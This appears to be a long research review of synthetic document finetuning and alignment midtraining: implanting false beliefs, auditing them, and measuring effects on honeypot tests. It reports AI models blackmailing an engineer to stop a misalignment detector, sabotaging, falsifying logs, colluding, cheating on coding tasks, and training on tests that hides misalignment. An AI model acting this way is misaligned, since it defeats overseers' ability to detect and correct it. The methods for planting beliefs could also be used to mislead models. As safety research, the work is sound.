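Prompting worked as well as training on documents until someone challenged the model. One false claim was that Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights, which they in fact rejected. When a system message told the models to answer according to what they believed, the prompted model gave the true result, while the model trained on documents gave the false one. AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a claim without changing the rest. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at some disadvantage because it works on single sentences, so the researchers had to split each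 long account into pieces.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a hybrid method that trains a model on documents with the relevant claim in the prompt, so that a prompt can later supply the belief. The method worked better than plain prompting, but the belief was still weaker than with ordinary SDF when someone pushed back over several turns.

Slocum and colleagues also checked whether their trained models were only pretending to believe what they had read, by comparing them with an untrained model told to pretend. The pretending model did well on direct questions but poorly when asked to scrutinise its own reasoning. This result differs from that of the honey replication, perhaps because the prompts differed. In a version of the harm test, where a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model kept to the false claim much less often than the trained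 one did, at least for subtle technical claims and for events before the end of the training data.

When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them more varied, the model's scores on direct questions hardly changed, but it became much better at using the claim in distant inferences. An auditor who asked only direct questions would therefore not discover that a corpus was too uniform. The researchers also found that beliefs that had survived four turns of argument weakened substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account. But a search that returned the false account swayed the original model in much the same way, so the weakening may reflect models' trust in search results more than a weakly held belief.

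### Where implanting fails

The method was least reliable on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false inverse-cube law applied it to physics problems and even used it to estimate the chance of finding planets around other stars. But it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When models compared the true and false accounts side by side, neither prompting nor training on documents produced much belief in such claims.

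The probability that the original model assigned to a claim predicted much of the outcome of training, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most measures (1 would be perfect prediction). Training usually instilled plausible claims with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while implausible ones needed more documents and more variety. For the claim about skipped code comments, the score on open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000 repeated ones. A developer could measure this prior probability before writing a corpus, but nobody has shown that it predicts changes in character as well as changes in factual belief.

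Even when the adversarial probe detects an implanted claim, the model may still believe it. When the researchers broke the probe's direction down into interpretable parts, some responded to false statements, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal something sounded. The synthetic documents use words of surprise far more often than web text does, so the probe may partly have detected their style. An auditor can also exploit this style, since asking a trained model whether it held any surprising beliefs often brought out the implanted claim.

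### From belief to disposition

Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts and left beliefs about values for later work. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* comes closer to studying values, but it trained models on liberal or conservative conversations instead of documents. The models' views shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but the shift still affected their results on a practical task that measured gender bias.

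Jose and Stastny's model passed every test of its new view of reward hacking, but the tests gave no sign of the misalignment that followed. Even before the model learned to hack, its behavior had worsened in a scenario where the company was about to install a misalignment detection system and the model had material it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the installation. Jose and Stastny suggest judging an implanted belief partly by whether it has a predictable effect on what the model learns next.

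The simplest safeguard is to test belief and disposition separately. For the bookkeeping documents, an auditor could test belief by asking the model what an AI assistant does when it finds it has entered an invoice twice. The auditor could test disposition by giving the model the accounts to manage, letting it discover such an error in its own earlier work, and recording whether it tells the client. The instructions should not mention honesty, or the test will measure how well the model follows a hint.

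### Documents that the model recognises as fabricated

A capable model might notice that a developer fabricated the documents. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an essay from June 2026 that its author labels speculative, argues that this could make the model distrust its makers. Nothing else in the training data corroborates invented articles about well-behaved AIs, and language models are good at inferring where a text came from. A model that recognised the articles as fabricated would also know, from real text, that its makers worry about controlling it. The essay's author fears that the model would then adopt a familiar role from fiction, the child who turns against its parents after discovering that they lied about the world, and that this could lead to scheming.

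No experiment has shown this happening. The nearest evidence is on whether models still learn from documents they recognize as synthetic, and so far they mostly do. When Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama to rate their documents, it rated those on most topics as highly synthetic, yet training on them changed its beliefs. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a description of SDF did not weaken the effect. Among models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the claims as much as smaller ones or more. But these models are much less capable than current ones, and the tests measured belief in the claims, not trust in the developer. Alignment pretraining has also used 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, according to the essay, about 550 times as much as Slocum and colleagues used per claim.

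Commenters on the essay doubted that a model would come to resent the documents this way. It would have to understand its situation while reading them, or recall them in detail later. It would also have to single them out from all the other synthetic text in its training, much of which serves ordinary purposes such as teaching technical subjects.

They also replied that a developer doesn't need to deceive the model and can say openly that the documents are synthetic stories written to give it a good start. Wang and colleagues had already recommended telling any widely deployed model that it had undergone SDF, partly because models often express discomfort about being taught falsehoods. Another option is to give more weight to real documents that show AI in a good light, although there may not be enough of them. The essay's author also prefers honest training data and cites Claude's constitution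 as an example because it sets out principles without trying to change the model's picture of the world.

Labelling synthetic documents as false seems to make them only slightly less effective. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and false, and this reduced belief only in the least plausible claims. But the model may not learn from the label. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that models learn claims labelled as fictional as if they were true. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, put such labels at both ends of each document, and the trained models correctly identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Penman proposes changing the training updates so that the model learns the content as fiction. Changing the label's wording may also help. In a small experiment, the LessWrong user gabeorosan found that models mostly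 ignored a flat statement that a document was false, but believed the document less if the label credited a known fiction writer.

Documents openly labelled as fiction might change a model's dispositions even if the model understands the label, because the change need not depend on a false belief. The stories in *Story Imprinting* made no claims about AI, yet they changed how an assistant treated people who insulted it. For the same reason, labelling bad examples may not stop a model from imitating them. Mayne and colleagues found that models can adopt malicious behaviour from chat transcripts that the training data explicitly flags as malicious.

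## Training runs with and without the documents

Tests of a model's beliefs indicate only indirectly how it will behave. Comparing its behaviour with that of a control run is more direct but can still mislead. The model trained on the documents may behave differently because it trained for longer, because its data included more text about AI safety in general, or because the test resembles its training text. Studies differ mainly in which of these explanations their control runs rule out.

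### Four models that read different things about AI

For *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Only the text about AI differed:

- The ordinary model trained on whatever the web text happened to say about AI.
- For the filtered model, a word list removed documents that discuss AI, or that pair a robot or similar being with words such as "kills" or "dangerous". This took out 9.3% of the pretraining text, and documents drawn at random from the rest filled the gap.
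- The misaligned model trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves badly.
- The aligned model got the same amount of synthetic text about the same kinds of choice, but in these documents the AI behaves well, often after considering the alternative.

The models then answered 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in these questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. Claude wrote the other 1,503 questions from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for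 them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned | 9% | 6% |

The most informative comparison is between the aligned and misaligned models. Both were trained on the same amount of synthetic text, in the same genres and about the same situations, so the 42-point gap between them has to come from what the AI in the documents does, rather than from extra text or attention to AI safety. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers made only one run per condition. They could not measure how much the results vary by chance, but chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large.

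The filtered model's result is harder to interpret. The researchers' deliberately broad word list removed a news report about a university panel on military ethics and a good deal of writing on science and software. The loss of that text could partly explain the fall from 45% to 31%. Simple ignorance about AI does not explain it, since random guessing would score 50%.

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Doing both brought the rate on the article questions down to 4%.

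### Questions that resemble the documents

Results on the textbook questions show that the aligned model had learned more than the right answers to particular scenarios. However, these questions still closely resemble the training text. The same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and about the same concerns, such as deception and power-seeking.

The questions also have clear right answers. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Because the answers are so clear, the questions measure what a model predicts an AI will do when the AI has no incentive to misbehave.

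Other results in *Alignment Pretraining* suggest that documents work better when they closely resemble the test. The researchers tried replacing the scenario documents with two collections of fiction. One contained out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a cheerful and steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. The other contained about 29,000 stories about a virtuous being identified by a special token. Both did much worse than the scenario documents. The researchers suggest this may be because the scenario documents resemble the test, or because most of the text in stories is plot and scenery. On a personality questionnaire, the aligned model scored lower than the ordinary one on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but the four models hardly differed on broad traits such as agreeableness, so the documents seem to have had a fairly narrow effect.

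A reader commenting on *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the same documents had little consistent effect on tests that resembled the documents less.

### Tests further from the documents

Kutasov and colleagues tested their models on situations their documents do not describe. They used honeypot evaluations, staged scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. In these, the model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

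The researchers suspected that a model in such a scene treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverts to behaving like AIs in fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They therefore had a base model write 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or similar tests. A model trained on these stories and then on a general set of chats misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chats.

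A larger corpus of constitution documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling when the corpus reached 350 million tokens. Part of the improvement came from adding about 12,000 stories in which an AI shows good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. These stories cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 when added to the other documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

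The test here is further from the training text than the one in *Alignment Pretraining*, which makes these results stronger in that respect. But the control is weaker because the baseline model skipped the document stage, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training or from training on so much text about ethics. A matched corpus about an AI that behaves badly would settle this, but a company may be reluctant to train a capable model on one.

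The fiction results also conflict, since stories helped Claude but did little for the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The researchers who studied the smaller models suggest that these models may have been unable to apply a lesson from low-stakes fiction to a high-stakes choice. The tests also differed, and a honeypot evaluation reads much more like a story than a two-option question does.

### The same content as documents and as chats

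Another kind of control keeps the content and changes the format. Kutasov and colleagues turned each document about the constitution into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with a lightly reworded version of the document. They then trained separate models on the two versions. For every type of document, the model trained on the documents did better than the one trained on the chats in tests of whether it remembered the constitution and avoided making things up about it. The models trained on documents did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

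The style of the documents also mattered. The researchers tried documents that describe Claude as following the constitution and documents claiming that an AI that follows one part of it also follows the rest. Imitations of web text and open-ended discussions of the constitution, like a student's report on a national constitution, worked better than either.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared training on documents with training on question-and-answer pairs, using a value that developers rarely train for, compassion towards animals. The documents were mostly invented memos, research abstracts and news articles, and many claimed that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals after training on fewer than 3,000 of these documents,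 and 40% after training on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs.

Much of that gap may come from the amount of training text rather than its format. The documents were far longer, and the model learned only from the assistant's side of the question-and-answer pairs. It therefore trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens from the documents and 0.19 million from the pairs, about 27 times as many. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and describe the result as a comparison of two whole training methods.

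### Recalling the constitution and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. They compared models trained on different mixes of documents and found that those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. They take this as a sign that the models had absorbed the content to some extent. But the models also differed in how much text they had trained on, and more text could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

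In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing how Gemini behaves, then asked it questions such as "What are three important values?" The early models named more of the intended traits than before but did not reliably show them in conversation. The models' behaviour improved only after the researchers reworked the documents.

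The wording of a question about values can also change the result. Kutasov and colleagues found that a trained model performed differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". They interpret this gap as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character. The gap remained after training on good examples of an assistant answering in line with the constitution, and it was also present in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. An auditor who asks only about Claude may be measuring the model's knowledge of a character instead of how it answers for itself.

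### Documents before demonstrations

Developers usually follow documents with demonstrations, so a control run should also show whether the documents add anything to what the demonstrations teach. In the cheese experiment by Li and colleagues, the two copies of the model served as controls for each other. The chats, format and general topic were the same for both, so only the explanations in the documents can account for their different preferences. Baines and colleagues reproduced a similar effect in their shipping experiment, then showed that a little contrary data easily overrides it.

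Cho and colleagues (2026) applied midtraining to a constitution. Baines and colleagues group this work with Claude's training because both rely on the expectation that post-training will bring out the intended character and that the documents will carry it into situations the post-training examples leave out.

Google DeepMind followed Li and colleagues' approach with a much more capable model. Its researchers trained Gemini on web-style documents, such as Reddit threads and emails, and then on chats in which Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the intended traits while giving advice. All four of their tests differed in some way from these single-turn chats:

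- The model acts as therapist to a client, played by another model, who tries to get it to confirm a delusion.
- The model has tools and a performance target that it could reach by breaking a rule.
- The model handles a company's email and could leak information when its goals or autonomy are under threat.
- An auditor model spends five turns trying to make the model violate a particular trait, and changes its strategy as it goes.

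The chats improved results on all four tests. The documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the effect of the chats.

The researchers spent many weeks getting the document stage to work because it kept damaging the model's abilities. This damage made the safety tests hard to interpret. A model that has lost the ability to use tools cannot break a rule with them, so it can look well behaved. It may also give a false excuse for not using them, which looks like dishonesty. Starting from a model that had not yet gone through post-training seemed to help, and mixing the synthetic chats with ordinary ones also reduced the damage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. Comparisons with a control run should cover abilities as well as conduct, since a loss of ability can be mistaken for a change in values.

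Google DeepMind also used control runs to check its own data. Many of the chats opened by validating the user's feelings, and the team thought this might lead the model to go along with delusions. When the team removed those chats and trained again, the share of the model's replies that opened with validation fell from 26% to 20%, but the model resisted delusions about as well as before.

### Training on the test

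Comparison with a control run can correctly show that a score improved and still give the wrong impression of the model. Kutasov and colleagues found this when they trained on scenarios much like their honeypot evaluations. Their best version of this data cut misbehaviour from 22% to about 3%, and increasing the data from about 30 million to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

They then tried chats in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, the person in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval. The assistant discusses the trade-offs and says the operators should set the limit themselves. Models trained on 3 million tokens of these chats did as well on the honeypot evaluations as models trained on the 85 million tokens of imitation tests.

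The model trained on advice did best on a broader automated assessment of conduct, while training on imitation tests brought no comparable improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on the imitation tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike those tests, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on a test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. An auditor therefore needs to know what else was in the training data before trusting a low score.

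The advice chats also show how much can depend on a single step in the pipeline. A model drafted each user's question, and a later step made the question more realistic. The model then answered under an instruction to follow the constitution, and a fresh copy of the model rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The researchers repeated the training with individual steps left out:

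| Version of the advice data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| All steps | about 1% |
| Questions not rewritten | 2% |
| Answers not rewritten | 19% |

Without the final rewriting, the data barely changed the rate from the 22% measured before any of this training. Yet the answers in that version already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and a reviewer would probably have found most of them acceptable.

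Which model writes the documents may matter in a similar way. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave identical templates to three models. Training on documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7% on the animal test, compared with 38.4% for documents from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for those from Grok-4-Fast. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained only once on each set of documents, so some of the difference could be chance.

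### What the control model reads instead

A stricter control is to train a model on text from the same pipeline about a different subject. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used documents on urban density, which they considered a politically similar topic. The model trained on documents about animals scored 55.7% on the animal test, and the one trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8%. This 11-point gap is a better estimate of the content's effect than the 37-point gap between documents and question-and-answer pairs, though the two gaps come from different experiments.

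Even so, the documents may have raised the score simply by drawing the model's attention to animals. The test rewards, among other things, mentioning harm to animals when the question does not bring it up, and any large set of documents about animals might encourage that. A corpus that dismissed animals' interests would be a better control for this. The animal documents also raised the model's score on a 15-question test that mostly concerns compassion towards people, which is some evidence of a broader change.

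Control text can have effects of its own. For *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write two corpora of advice chats and stories, each about 45 million tokens long. One corpus started from Claude's constitution and the other from a handbook on "careful work" that contains no ethical values. The pipelines were otherwise nearly identical, and the corpora were similarly varied. The researchers used each corpus to train small add-ons for several open models.

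The constitution corpus made the models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The careful-work corpus made them worse at resisting jailbreaks and less likely to refuse harmless requests. This fits earlier findings that almost any further finetuning can weaken a model's safety training.

A developer therefore has two useful comparisons, which answer different questions. If B is again the rate of some behaviour, then

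B(constitution) − B(no extra training)

is the change that users will experience, while

B(constitution) − B(careful work)

is closer to the effect of the values in the text. For resistance to jailbreaks, the latter was larger, because the constitution corpus first had to make up for the damage that any such training does. A baseline that skips the document stage may therefore understate what the content achieves. In other cases it could overstate it, if training on any carefully written text improves behaviour.

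### How much survives further training

All of these gains could disappear when the developer trains the model further. *Alignment Pretraining* gave its models identical post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by pairs of better and worse answers. It also trained versions with the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which were synthetic. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the article questions.

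| Synthetic documents | When added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 35% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Aligned | At the very end | 1% | 15% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misaligned | At the very end | 74% | 46% |

The aligned documents still had a clear effect after post-training, although post-training made all three models trained on them worse. The model trained on the documents throughout worsened only slightly, while the other two worsened much more. The researchers think this happened because the safety examples in post-training covered misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, but not deception or power-seeking.

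Adding 500 million tokens of aligned documents at the end of training worked almost as well as spreading about eleven times as many throughout. This helps auditors as well as developers, because a control run then has to repeat only the last stages. The setup also comes close to an experiment that the commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* asked for, in which a model is trained on the documents after ordinary pretraining.

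Training on the misaligned documents throughout unexpectedly produced a better-behaved model than the ordinary one (27% against 35%), while adding them late produced a worse one. Early exposure may give the model a clearer concept of bad behaviour, which post-training can then discourage. An auditor who tested only the base model would have wrongly predicted that including the documents throughout would make the final model behave worse.

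The researchers then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, as a customer might. All the models stayed close to their post-training levels. Results from an earlier, smaller run had suggested that some of them would return to their pretraining levels, but the researchers dropped that finding when it did not replicate in the larger run.

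Finetuning on harmful data can cause emergent misalignment, which is broadly bad behaviour well outside the subject of the training data. The team finetuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All four developed emergent misalignment, and the aligned documents gave no consistent protection.

None of this post-training included the kind of reinforcement learning that companies now use. Kutasov and colleagues tested that with four versions of a small Claude model:

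1. general chats only
2. constitution documents, then the same general chats
3. constitution documents, then high-quality chats about avoiding harm
4. constitution documents, then chats in which the assistant answers questions about its values

The researchers trained all four by reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmful behaviour, and tested them during training. The advantage from the documents and the better chats lasted throughout, and they report that it combined with reinforcement learning to give a better final model.

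Only the comparison between the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents, since both had the same chats. No version had the better chats without the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much of the last two versions' advantage came from the documents and how much from the better chats. The reinforcement learning also rewarded the kind of conduct that the developer wanted and the documents describe. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

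The effect of the animal documents was much less durable under further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh followed both their documents and their question-and-answer pairs with ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals.

| Further training examples | After documents | After question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

By 5,000 examples, the model trained with the documents no longer scored higher than the model trained without them. The second model's score rose by 11 points even though it was given no new text about animals, which suggests that the test partly measures how well a model answers questions in general.

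Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from that of *Alignment Pretraining* because they trained on documents after the model had become an assistant. But when they started from a base model in another experiment, ordinary finetuning still greatly reduced its compassion score, although reinforcement learning did not. The amount of text may be a better explanation. Their model was trained on about 5 million tokens of documents, while even the late versions in *Alignment Pretraining* were trained on 500 million. Nobody has yet varied the amount of text and the order of training separately to find out which matters.

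## Whether the effect survives later training and unfamiliar tests

Most of the experiments so far tested the documents under favourable conditions. Later training either encouraged the same dispositions as the documents or didn't cover their subject, and many of the tests resembled the training text. Three studies from 2026 removed some of these advantages.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

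In March 2026, OpenAI researchers tested the scenario documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI faces a choice and acts well, and a second copy on the same number in which the AI acts badly. A third copy got neither set.

All three copies then had the same supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect. The three copies ended up about equally capable.

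The researchers gave the three copies tests with three levels of similarity to the documents. The most similar were the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, on which the copies ranked as expected, with the aligned one first and the misaligned one last. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three copies scored much higher. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are slightly less similar to the documents.

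The researchers then ran seven chat tests. In one, they took anonymised ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception, had the model write the next reply, and used another model to look for deception in its reasoning. In another, they gave the model dilemmas from twelve fields, such as health and law, and scored its answers for concern about people's long-term wellbeing. A third was a version of the blackmail scenario. The aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The aligned copy did better on the blackmail test, and the misaligned copy on the dilemmas.

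The tests least like the training gave the model a task to carry out. Some measured whether it would secretly break rules, such as by falsifying a log, and others gave it coding problems it could pass only by cheating. The aligned copy did best on log falsification and on a test of collusion with another AI, but worst on a test that required checking a long document. The three copies' average scores across all these tests did not differ significantly.

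Reasoning training had a larger effect than the documents did. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on, although its tasks were unrelated to safety.

### When bad examples help

Both copies trained on documents did at least as well on every chat test as the copy that skipped them, and substantially better on the dilemmas and on blackmail. Documents about badly behaved AIs helped too, so at least part of the gain must come from something the two corpora share. If the researchers had compared only the aligned copy with the one that skipped the documents, they might have attributed the gain to the good conduct in the text.

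A simple model shows what the misaligned run adds. Suppose that any text about AI alignment changes a score by t, and that the conduct of the AI in the text adds c if it is good and subtracts c if it is bad. Then

aligned − no documents = t + c

misaligned − no documents = t − c

so c is half the gap between the two trained copies. On five of the chat tests c was close to zero, and on the dilemmas it was negative. Real effects need not add up this neatly, but without the misaligned run an auditor cannot estimate c at all.

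The researchers have no firm explanation, but they hypothesize that documents of either kind make alignment failures more salient to the model, which then learns good habits from reinforcement learning more efficiently. In *Alignment Pretraining*, misaligned documents spread throughout training also left the model better behaved after post-training, which fits this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, sorting documents by whether the AI in them behaves well may be of little use to a reviewer.

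OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. The researchers tried only one kind of document at one point in training, and they think 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### A clerk with two possible motives

Baines and colleagues tested what happens when later training slightly contradicts the documents. In their fictional shipping task, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter with no mention of cost, and another describes clerks who maximise profit.

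The following run, from their finetuning data, needs three sailors for five days and has a difficulty of 4. Each quote consists of a fixed fee, a daily rate multiplied by 15 sailor-days, and a supplement.

| Crew | Skill | Quote in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 40 + (20 × 15) + 65 = 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 235 + (15 × 15) + 50 = 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 245 + (30 × 15) + 100 = 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 245 + (35 × 15) + 45 = 815 |
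| Aldren | 3 | 105 + (45 × 15) + 110 = 890 |

The charter rules out any crew whose skill is below the difficulty of the run, which leaves only Kest. Kest is also the cheapest, so the example answer, which gives only the name, could come from a clerk who follows the charter or one who cares about profit. If Kest's fixed fee were 240 instead of 40, its quote would rise to 605, and a clerk who cared about profit would switch to Uvara, while one who followed the charter would still choose Kest. The researchers finetuned their models on runs where both motives lead to the same crew and tested them on runs where they lead to different crews.

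The main model was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, trained on 190 million tokens of documents. The table shows how often it chose the charter's crew, including the drop from 90% to 13% described earlier and the results of the control run.

| Training text before finetuning | All 8,192 examples fit both motives | 164 examples favour profit |
|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 90% | 13% |
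| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% |

The documents' contribution fell from 53 percentage points to 8. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised the 13% figure to only 17%.

The model's switch is reasonable in one respect. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so profit explains all of the finetuning data and the charter explains only 98% of it. The documents might therefore matter only when the examples favour neither motive, but this cannot be the whole explanation. In another run, the examples favoured neither motive overall, since a tenth supported the charter and a tenth supported profit, yet most of the documents' effect still disappeared.

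The 164 examples also made the model sensitive to price. Before, it chose the charter's crew however much more that crew charged. Afterwards, it chose that crew less often as the price difference grew.

The effect of the profit documents held up better in the reverse experiment. When 164 examples favoured the charter, the model trained on profit documents chose the charter's crew 38% of the time, compared with 77% for the control. Baines and colleagues saw significant resistance to contrary examples only in this case.

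### Repeating an earlier success

The same researchers repeated two experiments by Li and colleagues, and the results were more favourable to documents. In the more realistic one, a model trains on documents about a specification for a safe assistant, then on chats that follow it, and finally faces honeypot evaluations. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the chats with ones that go against the specification. These are the rates of misbehaviour for Qwen2.5-32B:

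| Chats that go against the specification | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

When 2% of the chats went against the specification, the documents still cut misbehaviour by about half. At 20%, the Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as the ordinary released version. A newer model, Qwen3-32B, did not return to its ordinary rate of misbehaviour until 80% of the chats went against the specification. Contrary data weakened the documents' effect in both models, but much more gradually than in the shipping task.

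The other experiment was the one with cheese preferences, which the researchers repeated on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents had changed what the models learned from the chats, or had simply made the models more pro-American, say, without any help from the chats. If T is how strongly a model shows the trait, the following quantity separates the two:

T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

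The interaction between documents and chats is positive when their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Of the twelve interactions measured across six models and two traits, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. In three of the models, the documents about American values produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese chats than with them. A control run that leaves out the chats is therefore as informative as one that leaves out the documents.

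### Rules that no example demonstrates

Developers hope documents will guide a model in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. To test this, Baines and colleagues used finetuning examples that all favoured the charter but involved only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. The missing rules were a weekly limit on runs and a tie-break based on how often a crew had been deferred. When the right choice depended on a missing rule, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly with or without the documents.

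Even this gain came partly from demonstrations, because half of the charter documents worked through a specific case. When the researchers replaced those documents for the two missing rules with ones that only described the rules, the gain shrank in both models. They also removed the worked cases for all seven rules from the corpus of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, and finetuned that model on examples that fit both motives.

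| Training text for Gemma 3 12B | Chose the charter's crew |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 22% |
| Descriptions only | 37% |
| Descriptions and worked cases | 65% |

About two-thirds of the effect depended on the worked cases. The true share may be higher, because the descriptive documents were not fully separated from the worked cases. One published descriptive sample still compares two named crews, one with three deferrals and the other with one.

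The researchers also invented a programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and functions cannot return values. They trained three models on documents about it and then on coding examples that used four of its rules. Four other rules, such as writing AND in capitals, appeared only in the documents. The table shows how often the models followed these other rules when a problem called for them.

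| Model | Before the examples | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Models that had not read the documents almost never followed these rules, so the documents had taught the models a good deal. Training on examples of the four demonstrated rules then weakened what the models had learned about the other four, which surprised the researchers. They had picked example solutions that did not use those other four rules, so the examples weakened the rules without contradicting them.

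The finetuned models solved more of the problems whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules, but nearly always with workarounds instead of the rules. For example, they multiplied two matrices with nested lists even though Python 4 has an operator for this. An auditor who only checked whether the programs ran would have missed the loss and concluded that the models had learned the whole language.

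### Reinforcement learning in place of examples

The shipping results so far come from supervised finetuning. Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which required a model that could reason. They trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on the documents and added the resulting parameter changes to Google's finished assistant. The rewards came only from runs where the charter and profit agreed.

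With supervised examples, this model chose the charter's crew 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the control. When reinforcement learning replaced the examples and the models answered without reasoning first, the gap was 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. When the models could reason first, the documents gave this model a moderate advantage, which decreased slightly over 256 steps of training.

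The model's written reasoning suggests how the documents lost their influence. The model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. In a separate check on Gemma 3 27B, a reminder to follow the charter made a significant difference only when it included the full text of the rules.

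Reinforcement learning did less harm in the Python 4 experiment. Use of the undemonstrated rules rose during training but levelled off at around 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70%.

Most results in these experiments come from a single training run, and the general chat training used only a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's full post-training. The charter is also invented, so nothing in pretraining supports it. Pretraining would support a corpus about honesty, because people have written about honesty for centuries, and this might make the corpus's effect harder to remove.

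### Controlling which habits carry over

O'Brien and colleagues studied later training that teaches something useful and something harmful at once. Their synthetic documents attribute dangerous advice to a special mode marked by an invented word. They rewrote the harmful finetuning answers in German, in capitals, in Shakespearean English or in verse to test whether a model could learn the useful part without the harmful part. They then tested the model without the invented word.

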